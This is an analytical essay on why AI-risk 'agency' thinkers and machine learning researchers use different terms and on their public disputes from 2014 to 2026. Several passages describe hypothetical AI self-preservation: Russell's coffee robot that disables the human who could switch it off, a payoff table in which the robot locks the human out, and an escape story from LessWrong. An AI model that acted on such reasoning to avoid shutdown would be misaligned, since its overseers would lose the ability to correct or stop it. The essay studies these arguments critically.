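The two sides may simply have needed different terms because they were describing different systems. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, describes two approaches to the risks of future systems. The "Engineering" approach starts from faults in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse, while the "Philosophy" approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems. Steinhardt has found that committed engineers tend to consider the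 philosophers confused, while committed philosophers consider most of the engineering irrelevant.

On this explanation, each group uses the language that suits its work. An engineer with a trained network has a loss and a test score to report. Someone reasoning about a machine that does not exist has neither, but can assume the machine has a goal and work out what follows.

The standard of success differs too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do on average, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and gets 99.9% of them right. It makes 1,000 mistakes a day, which would be excellent for a spam filter. If one kind of mistake were irreversible, those 1,000 cases would matter far more than the other 999,000, and readers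 could learn almost nothing about them from the average. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers the aviation target only as an analogy, because nobody has the data to set such a target for AI.

Worst-case reasoning may also explain why some people assume that a superintelligence would be arbitrarily intelligent, a habit that annoys machine learning researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who works on safety, describes this habit in the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. In the classic LessWrong story, an AI allowed to answer only one yes-or-no question a day notices tiny rounding errors in its hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and plans its escape. People who tell such stories make the assumption because they do not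 know how intelligent a superintelligence would be. It is reasonable for someone designing containment with a margin of safety, but it has no support as a forecast of what a real system will do, and Krueger notes that many people object to it.

In 2018 Jon Gauthier, a machine learning researcher, used an analogy to explain why people concerned about AI systems far in the future might avoid the terms of current engineering altogether. New York in the 1890s had more than 100,000 working horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk driving, which no planner of the 1890s could have prepared for.

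Gauthier thought that much safety research ran the same risk, which he called a "paradigmatic gap". He was replying to researchers such as Paul Christiano, who thought that very powerful AI might come from existing methods like reinforcement learning, so that work on those methods would stay useful. Gauthier pointed out that this assumed engineers would keep training systems before releasing them, using rewards, and adjusting parameters in small steps. If any of this changed, the researchers' solutions might no longer work, or might solve a problem that no longer existed. He was confident only that the most philosophical work would survive such a change.

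Gauthier expected most of these assumptions to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, the leading developers still rely on all of them, so the decision to work on current methods in 2018 has held up so far. The agency view also relies on an assumption about design that could prove wrong, which is that AI systems will be agents. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) counts agents as one of ten kinds of AI system, alongside estimators, dialogue systems and swarms. It found that safety research as a whole leaned heavily towards a few paradigms and did too little to anticipate others.

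Subject matter cannot fully explain the split, since other people discussed the same hypothetical machines in other terms. Hibbard wrote about learning values from examples, and Drexler wrote about collections of specialised services. The lack of a real machine made utility functions convenient but not necessary.

### Institutions

The split may have come from separate institutions. A machine learning researcher usually takes a doctorate, applies for grants and submits papers to conferences. By the late 2010s, someone who worried about superintelligence could learn the subject on a forum, get money from a private donor and publish the results on the same forum. Separate training programmes followed. If this explanation is right, the agency language should be common among people who came through the newer institutions and little known outside them. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers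 are unfamiliar with its basic terms.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of this system. They treated AI safety as an *epistemic culture*, meaning the shared habits by which a research community produces, checks and accepts claims, and asked how the community develops and maintains itself. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked, lists the four sites they examined:

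- online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a *Superintelligence* reading group, finds the forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building large language models and spends evenings reading forum papers about how to make them safer. At each step the student meets more people who have read the same things.

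Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Ahmed wondered what the money would do to a small, close community. Some of it paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. According to Ahmed, the professors thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Bankman-Fried's fund closed after his company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing. Although donors helped keep the two sides apart, in this case their money also brought academics in.

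Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in detail and deliberately leave others aside. We therefore cannot tell from their study whether AI safety is more closed than machine learning, which has its own conferences, jargon and rankings. They ask how the community sustains itself, and they give no particular reason why its founders wrote about utility functions.

*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) is the best-known account of why safety researchers stay away from machine learning conferences. It is a "stylized" summary of a few conversations with people outside universities and the big AI companies. When Krueger urged them to publish, they objected that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

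Krueger also suggested, cynically, that not publishing gives researchers a moat around their work. Newcomers must come to them, and nobody with more experience shows up to prove them wrong. One reader objected that anyone can read a forum post for free. Another thought that the stated reasons for not publishing were the real ones, or at most that people exaggerated the effort because academic writing is boring and frustrating. Krueger replied that he meant only that their behaviour created a moat, not that anyone had planned one.

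Some readers defended the forums as a better way to do science. Under *Publish or perish*, a former neuroscientist wrote that experts discuss journal articles in private but criticise forum posts publicly and much sooner. Another researcher estimated that, for some projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve the time left for real progress. The reply was that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only the effects on themselves will publish too little. An outsider who had read the forum for years complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields".

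Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds funding and the slowness of conferences to Krueger's list. US government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on private donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism came from inside the network it describes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a very long time at the pace of the leading AI companies.

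Transformer also reports that, according to researchers in language processing, newcomers who study the inner workings of neural networks keep reinventing existing methods because they do not engage with the mainstream conferences. This separation may make research less reliable too. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. However, the sample is tiny, one person did all the coding, and there was no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which may be no better.

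Several of these reasons apply only to recent years, since nobody in 2005 had to keep pace with new models. Machine learning researchers have also drifted away from formal publication, and many have already seen a conference's most important papers on social media by the time it opens. Bostrom worked at Oxford and published in philosophy journals, yet his arguments closely resembled those Yudkowsky published on a blog. The forums let thousands of people learn the agency language without having to defend it to a machine learning audience, but they did not create it.

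### Exclusion

Safety researchers may have kept to themselves because other researchers rejected them. Sociologists use the term *boundary work* for scientists' efforts to mark some people or questions as outside their science. This can have practical consequences because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out about AI safety, a field's boundaries help determine who counts as an expert. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the people worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared this attitude to suspicion of someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

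Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four historical reasons:

- The survival of humanity involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of new technologies.
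- Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and authors prefer those because they are more concrete.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Only the science-fiction reason is about disrepute, and it concerns academics who avoided the subject, not reviewers who rejected papers. The silence about harms affected every kind of computing research. Critch and Krueger quote computer scientists who complained in 2018 that their colleagues wrote only about the expected benefits of their work, as if medical researchers left out side effects. If authors prefer concrete examples, someone worried about extinction may publish a paper about a cleaning robot, so there is more interest than the shortage of explicit writing suggests. Critch and Krueger offer the four reasons as possibilities and do not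 try to measure them.

Critics of the AI industry have had similar trouble with computing venues. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that contains Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that several papers in the issue had struggled to get published and that earlier reviewers had found them too negative about the community. Ahmed and the people she studied may both have faced a general dislike of criticism.

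The main conferences did not exclude AI safety permanently, either. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes workshops and panels on AI safety as a regular fixture of the large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Reviewers did reject a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues that restated the agency arguments in machine learning terms, but the big conferences reject most submissions. Rejection by reviewers was not among the three reasons in Krueger's conversations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who expect a rejection may never submit a paper.

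The agency side drew boundaries too. To join the Alignment Forum, even a professional alignment researcher must first win the trust of existing members. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that LessWrong moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and that 56.5% of the site's members work in computing. The boundary therefore divided people within the profession. One reader of Krueger's post blamed the habit of not publishing on Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia". That is a guess about his motives, though Yudkowsky himself had written of a "clash of cultures" in 2008.

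### Ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the interest in superintelligence to overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, after their initials. The best known are transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human abilities and lengthen life; rationalism, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing; effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; and longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The others are extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, whose followers look forward to superhuman minds or the settlement of space.

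*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, argues that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the evidence, drawn from writings by leading figures, press investigations of projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Torres, who spent ten years in the TESCREAL movements, told Hendrix that the field of AI safety came directly out of them.

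Much of the biography is right. Yudkowsky's institute was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and the first large project at Bostrom's institute was on human enhancement. Bostrom also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanist beliefs help explain why anyone in 2000 would devote a career to a machine nobody knew how to build.

Ideological explanations are much less useful for explaining the difference in language. Torres argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic emerged from the same movements as the Bostrom–Yudkowsky view, and all three companies build their systems with machine learning. If one ideology inspired leading users of both vocabularies, it can't explain why the vocabularies differ. Ray Kurzweil, probably the most famous believer in a coming technological singularity, argued from graphs of computing power and had little need for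 utility functions.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds are not special and that AI will shape the future, but objects that people often hold one of the beliefs without the others. The label also covers people with opposite views on AI. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. The fear of AI is also older than some of the movements. In 1960, more than half a century before anyone called themselves a longtermist, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*).

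Even a correct account of an idea's origins does not settle whether the idea is true. Machine learning researchers use statistical regression every day, although Francis Galton, who introduced it, also founded eugenics. The proof about the shutdown button likewise depends on its assumptions and logic, regardless of what the researchers behind it hoped for from the future. But an idea's origins can be a good reason to check the arguments for it, because people who look forward to superintelligence may be too easily convinced that it is coming, and rich donors can make a question look more urgent than it is.

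Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries about AI or something else depends on whether they believe AI may kill everyone within 30 years, and that belief is reason enough to worry without any theory about distant generations.

Gebru and Torres also argue, separately from their historical argument, that a system meant to do everything has no defined use, so engineers cannot design tests to show where it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a limited purpose. Their reasoning is close to machine learning's own theory of what a test score can guarantee.

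### The divide between safety and ethics

Gebru works in AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Disagreements between AI ethics and AI safety are sometimes mistaken for the split between the agency view and machine learning. Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart safety and ethics are. They collected 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 mixed the two. They then linked authors who had written papers together.

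By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, more than chance could explain. Just 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%. Individual authors were less divided, and 51% of the 4,564 with at least two papers had published work that touched on both fields.

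Both groups in the study publish at mainstream conferences, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and did not cover forum posts, where much of the agency literature appeared. The study therefore does not measure the distance between Bostrom's readers and machine learning researchers. It does matter for the institutional explanation, because the two groups stayed apart while going to many of the same conferences. Persuading safety researchers to submit papers, as Krueger wanted, might therefore not be enough to get others to work with them.

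### Why Russell used agency terms

Several of the explanations do not easily account for Stuart Russell. He co-wrote the standard textbook, so he was not an outsider. He did not need a forum to find readers, and he knew what neural networks were. Yet when he took up the problem in 2014, he wrote about "value alignment", and he has since discussed machines with objectives that may not match our own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* describes this research programme as shifting the aim from "merely optimal" systems to "provably beneficial" ones.

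The explanation from subject matter fits Russell well, since he was writing about machines more capable than any that existed. But he already had the vocabulary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues credit him and Norvig with popularising the view of AI as the study of agents in the 1990s, before effective altruism or LessWrong existed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom followed the same trend. Machine learning was then one of several branches of AI. After 2012 it became nearly the whole field, and its terms became the mainstream ones. Much of the difference between the two languages therefore arose because the mainstream changed.

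Russell is only one person, and because he co-wrote a textbook about agents, he was already more likely than most computer scientists to talk about them. Someone who had spent a career on neural networks and then adopted the agency vocabulary would be a better test.

### Why the gap outlasted 2012

If timing had been the main cause, AlexNet should have started to bring the two sides together, but MIRI turned to foundational mathematics the following year. Ten years after AlexNet, Steinhardt put the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for the Philosophy approach at about 0%. In a companion post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that the field usually based its predictions on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he recommended a roughly even mix. These are one insider's impressions, but he was more sympathetic to philosophy than most of his colleagues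 and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dislike of it.

AlexNet classified photographs and did not plan, so nobody could use it to test predictions about planning machines, and people who feared such machines could regard it as irrelevant. It also made machine learning researchers more confident in judging methods by benchmarks, which had just served them better than decades of theory. This gave them less reason to listen to theorists who had no results to report.

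A cause of the original split must have been present at the start, and anything that kept the split going must have lasted. The table compares 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, with 2022, when Steinhardt gave his estimate.

| Possible cause | Present in 2001? | Present in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks could do little | Yes | No |
| The machines in question did not exist | Yes | Yes |
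| Separate forums, donors and training | Barely: one small institute with private backing | Yes |
| Researchers considered the subject disreputable | Little evidence, since few had heard of it | Yes, though workshops had become common |
| Transhumanist or longtermist beliefs | Yes, on the agency side | Yes, among some people on both sides |

Timing and subject best explain how the split started, and ideology explains the interest in the subject. Institutions and exclusion came too late to start it, but they could keep it going after neural networks began to work, partly because each made the other worse. Researchers who expected a cold reception wrote for a forum, in terms that conference reviewers did not know, which gave the reviewers more reason to think the work was not serious. For some established academics, the agency vocabulary itself became a reason to stop reading. Krueger wrote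 that confident claims on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be rational agents, led them to place its members at the "peak of 'mount stupid'", where people with the least knowledge are the most confident.

The hostility has since faded faster than the difference in language. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

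## Public disputes between the two sides since 2014

People on each side have accused the other of attacking them instead of answering their arguments. A criticism is *tribal* if it rests on who the opponents are, such as their credentials, motives or movement, and *substantive* if it disputes a premise of their argument. Many public remarks are both. One way to separate the two is to remove everything about the opponents and see whether a claim remains. Nothing remains of "Elon Musk is not an AI researcher", but "Elon Musk has read too much Bostrom and thinks a machine could improve itself without limit, which is impossible" still contains the claim that no machine could improve itself without limit, which somebody could answer.

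Most direct exchanges between the two sides did not consist mainly of tribal criticism, though they are often described that way. The description fits much of the press coverage, and many interviews and social media posts since 2023.

### "Genuine" AI researchers in the press

Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned publicly about AI in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out. Some journalists responded that people who actually built AI knew better. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) collected examples. *Popular Science* wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. The website Fusion contrasted Musk and Hawking with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu.

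These articles argued from credentials, but Ng gave a reason. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was claiming that the problem is too distant to work on usefully yet. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Overpopulation would build up slowly enough for colonists to deal with it once they noticed it, but they would have to solve the problem of air before they landed.

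Alexander answered the claim that no real AI researcher takes AI risk seriously by listing ten prominent researchers who had expressed concern about superintelligence or expected it to transform the world, including Russell, Hutter, Legg and Sutton. He also named the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The list refutes the claim, but it doesn't show that those researchers are right. One reader objected that people who expect powerful AI are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that anyone who dismisses outsiders as ignorant and insiders as biased has ruled out ever trusting anyone. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then neither side can appeal to credentials, and both have to rely on their arguments.

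Alexander also thought that the famous sceptics and worriers wanted nearly the same thing, which was for a few capable people to start on the problem without panic or bans. Even LeCun, whom he considered the most vocal sceptic, had said that an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off but that "we still need to think about it". LeCun had a professional reason to dislike alarming headlines, since he believed hype had killed AI four times in five decades. According to Alexander, the serious disagreement was about whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to prepare once they saw it coming.

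### Puerto Rico and the 2015 NIPS symposium

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people from institutes working on AI risk. Sutton told the audience that human-level AI might well arrive within their lifetimes and would not be under human control. Bostrom and LeCun both signed an open letter, published that month, calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave $10 million for such research. The first grants went to 37 projects, many of them in university computer science departments and one at MIRI.

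The letter is good evidence against the claim that the two sides only traded insults. It is weaker evidence that they agreed, because a researcher who believed nothing in *Superintelligence* but wanted more reliable image recognition had as much reason to sign as Bostrom did.

The two sides argued in public in December 2015, at a symposium during the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Conn (2015) reported on it in *The AI Wars* for the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in showing that researchers were coming round to its concerns. Ng now compared worries about human-level AI to worries about travel to Alpha Centauri. LeCun said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant. He added that machines would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and that he saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation.

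Legg replied that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized" and that it was better to prepare before anyone needed the answers. Ng said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI, but he did not want to spend his own time on it and was much more worried about unemployment. LeCun thought the world would cope with lost jobs as it had after the steam engine, but Ng disagreed because technology now changes faster. Bostrom was optimistic about unemployment, saying that aristocrats, children and retired people had all managed to enjoy life without jobs.

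According to Conn, the panellists disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, and all of them expected AI to improve in small steps. But LeCun's remark about instincts did not address Omohundro's argument that a machine could have reasons to stay switched on without any instinct. This misunderstanding came up again four years later.

### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

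The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who expected superintelligence later than that were not worried about it. Russell was worried, yet he had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom, too, thought that superintelligence might well arrive later than most surveyed experts expected. His own survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers had asked about harm. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

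Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. Someone can expect a danger in 40 years and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling engineers who study nuclear meltdowns that they are ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

Etzioni's article also made a tribal attack by quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell called the article an ad hominem attack, though they also accused Etzioni of setting a "trap". Etzioni apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom accepted. In a printed response, Etzioni agreed that personal attacks had no place in the debate but maintained that scientists should assess the risk using data. His own data had measured something other than the risk, but this disagreement was at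 least about evidence.

### Yudkowsky on machine learning researchers

Yudkowsky could be just as dismissive. In the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described a panel of famous AI researchers who mostly agreed that human-level AI was far away. He suspected that researchers made such forecasts partly because they struggled to get current systems to work. Even if this explains their forecasts, it doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

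But he also asked the panel to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, suggestions included a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. The question was fair because it asked for predictions that could turn out to be wrong, which is the standard machine learning researchers apply to each other.

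Five years later, Yudkowsky's tone was harsher. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives more than 40 reasons to expect disaster, most of them claims about machines or about how researchers would have to work on them. But it also says that nearly everyone in AI safety was there to work on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. By then, much of the field was made up of machine learning researchers. This accusation is hard for them to answer, since any paper they offer in reply could count as further evidence against them.

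### The Facebook debate of 2019

The most detailed public exchange took place on Facebook in September 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave some animals this drive, they wrote, but AI did not have to evolve and so need not have it.

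A reader answered that survival and power would be useful for almost any goal, whether or not a machine had a drive for them. Russell then described a simple Markov decision process in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, and Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

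Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- They could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, as education and laws do for people.
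- Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
- A second machine designed only to stop a dangerous one would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. Russell did not use that word in the passage LeCun quoted, but he did say that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". The insult evidently still hurt, but none of LeCun's five answers depended on his history with Russell.

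Zador asked why switching off the human would be the best plan, since other people might retaliate or send robots to protect each other. He argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best solution to the particular problem he had described. He added that researchers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

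A calculation shows what each of them had right. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it delivers. If disabling the human is risky, suppose that doing so brings a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot. If the designers add a safeguard, suppose the robot loses 100 points for harming a person. In the last row, the robot can lock the kitchen door, a simpler version of Zador's force field.

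| What the robot does | Russell's problem | With a risk of retaliation | With a penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human | **1** | 0.95 | −99 |
| Locks the human out | Not available | **1** | **1** |

Russell's result holds in the problem he posed, and retaliation or a penalty is enough to reverse it, as Zador and LeCun said. But the robot still avoids being switched off if it has a less noticeable way to do so that nobody thought to penalise. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute made this point in the thread, writing that there were too many caveats to add each one to the objective by hand.

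LeCun compared a powerful machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also wondered why people would build machines that did not share their values. Russell answered that they did so all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that chose content to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell wrote "QED", arguing that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

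Both sides could cite this example, since it shows that a competent company can choose a bad objective and later replace it. But Facebook's system could not foresee or prevent the replacement. Bengio raised the harder case of an AI intelligent enough to foil attempts to correct its objective.

LeCun suggested using an equally powerful AI to set that objective, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those made by a second network, the generator. Bengio objected that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers stop updating the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator eventually produces the same output over and over. This ordinary machine learning argument supports a worry that usually comes from the agency side, that a strong optimiser will exploit the flaws in a fixed measure.

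The difference in vocabulary was clear when Russell said that Omohundro's argument applied to any system that works by optimising a fixed objective, which he thought covered nearly all existing AI. LeCun answered that such systems are trained in advance and then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". He was right about a program that labels photographs, which does not predict the effects of its outputs. Russell, however, was asking what would happen if engineers kept the same general plan and made the systems much better at achieving their objectives. LeCun thought this was arguing about "the sex of angels", because nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world.

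By the end they agreed on a good deal. LeCun proposed that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. If failure meant the death of eight billion people, the remaining 0.1% would be eight million expected deaths. People who agreed about the odds could therefore still disagree about how much to spend on safety.

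### Turner's verdict on the debate

Alexander Turner was trying to prove his theorem about instrumental convergence when the debate took place, and he wished he had finished in time to send it to the participants. More than a year later, he called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about which objectives a machine might have, and then argued about how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy. He thought anyone worried about trained systems should instead have asked how likely training was to produce a power-seeking policy.

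Russell had proved that disabling the human is best in one problem with one objective, but he had not shown how common such objectives are. LeCun's comments on safeguards concerned the objectives that sensible designers would choose, while his remark about systems trained in advance concerned whether a trained policy pursues its objective at all. Because the participants moved between these questions without saying so, each could make a correct point that did not answer the other side's.

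Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thought LeCun and Zador made a good point that people choose an AI's objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. He most harshly criticized the article's subtitle, which argued that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. Even if evolution produces survival instincts, something else might too. Turner doubted that anyone had changed their mind much, and confusion seems to have been a bigger obstacle than hostility.

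### The extinction statement and the "silent majority"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. The claim that only outsiders worried about AI was no longer plausible. But the statement gave no argument, so its force came entirely from who had signed it, and the worried side was now relying on credentials, as the press had in 2015.

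LeCun did not sign. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" that June. Business Today's *'Completely ridiculous'* describes an interview a few weeks earlier in which he gave his reasons. He said Musk and others might have got their fears from Bostrom's book or Yudkowsky's writing. He also rejected the premise of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent machine rapidly improves itself beyond all control, arguing that no process in the real world stays exponential for very long.

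LeCun's objection is correct, but self-improvement that eventually stops may still go too far. A population of bacteria stops growing when it runs out of food, but by then it may have killed the patient. To rule out the danger, LeCun would have to show that self-improvement must stop at a level that people can still control.

In an October Facebook post, reported in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, LeCun urged the "silent majority" of AI scientists, those who trusted the technology, to speak up. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design safe and powerful AI, and he compared releasing such systems for anyone to download to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun said researchers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and he rejected the weapons comparison on the grounds that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence. LeCun's post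 appealed to group loyalty, but the argument that followed was mostly about engineering and policy.

Attacks on motives also became more common. That autumn, Ng said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Companies may well exaggerate a risk to get regulation that helps them, but that could not explain the warnings from Hinton or from university professors like Bengio.

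LeCun's harshest remarks were about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warns about AI while building it. According to The Decoder, LeCun wrote that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex". Insults aside, it is fair to ask why someone who thinks a technology might kill everyone would work on it, but that question is about Amodei's conduct, not about AI itself.

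### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will have goals that nobody intended and will kill everyone. Much of their case is now about training. They say engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers without knowing what goals will result.

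One chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", compares today's AI developers to alchemists. Rahimi and Recht made the same comparison to a NeurIPS audience in 2017, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's insult. The comparison means that developers cannot predict what their methods will produce, and many of them would agree.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, praised the book for being honest about its authors' fears and the policies they want. He disagreed with what he called its "binary" picture, with current AI on one side and superintelligence on the other. Like Garfinkel, he expected more continuous development, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the first real test will come when failure is already fatal.

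Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of the danger available to general readers, but he disliked the final part. He was not convinced that everyone would die, because the book left out counterarguments he considered crucial. Both reviews were substantive but not typical of the field, since Barak and Shlegeris already worked on safety and wrote for readers of LessWrong.

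### LeCun and Bengio on goals, 2026

By 2026 the main public argument about goals was between two pioneers of deep learning. One of them, Bengio, had taken up a central argument of the agency view. In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, he wrote that nobody gives a language model the goal of survival, but that staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. He added that models also learn self-preservation by imitating human writing, much of which is about people trying to survive. Omohundro had not considered this cause.

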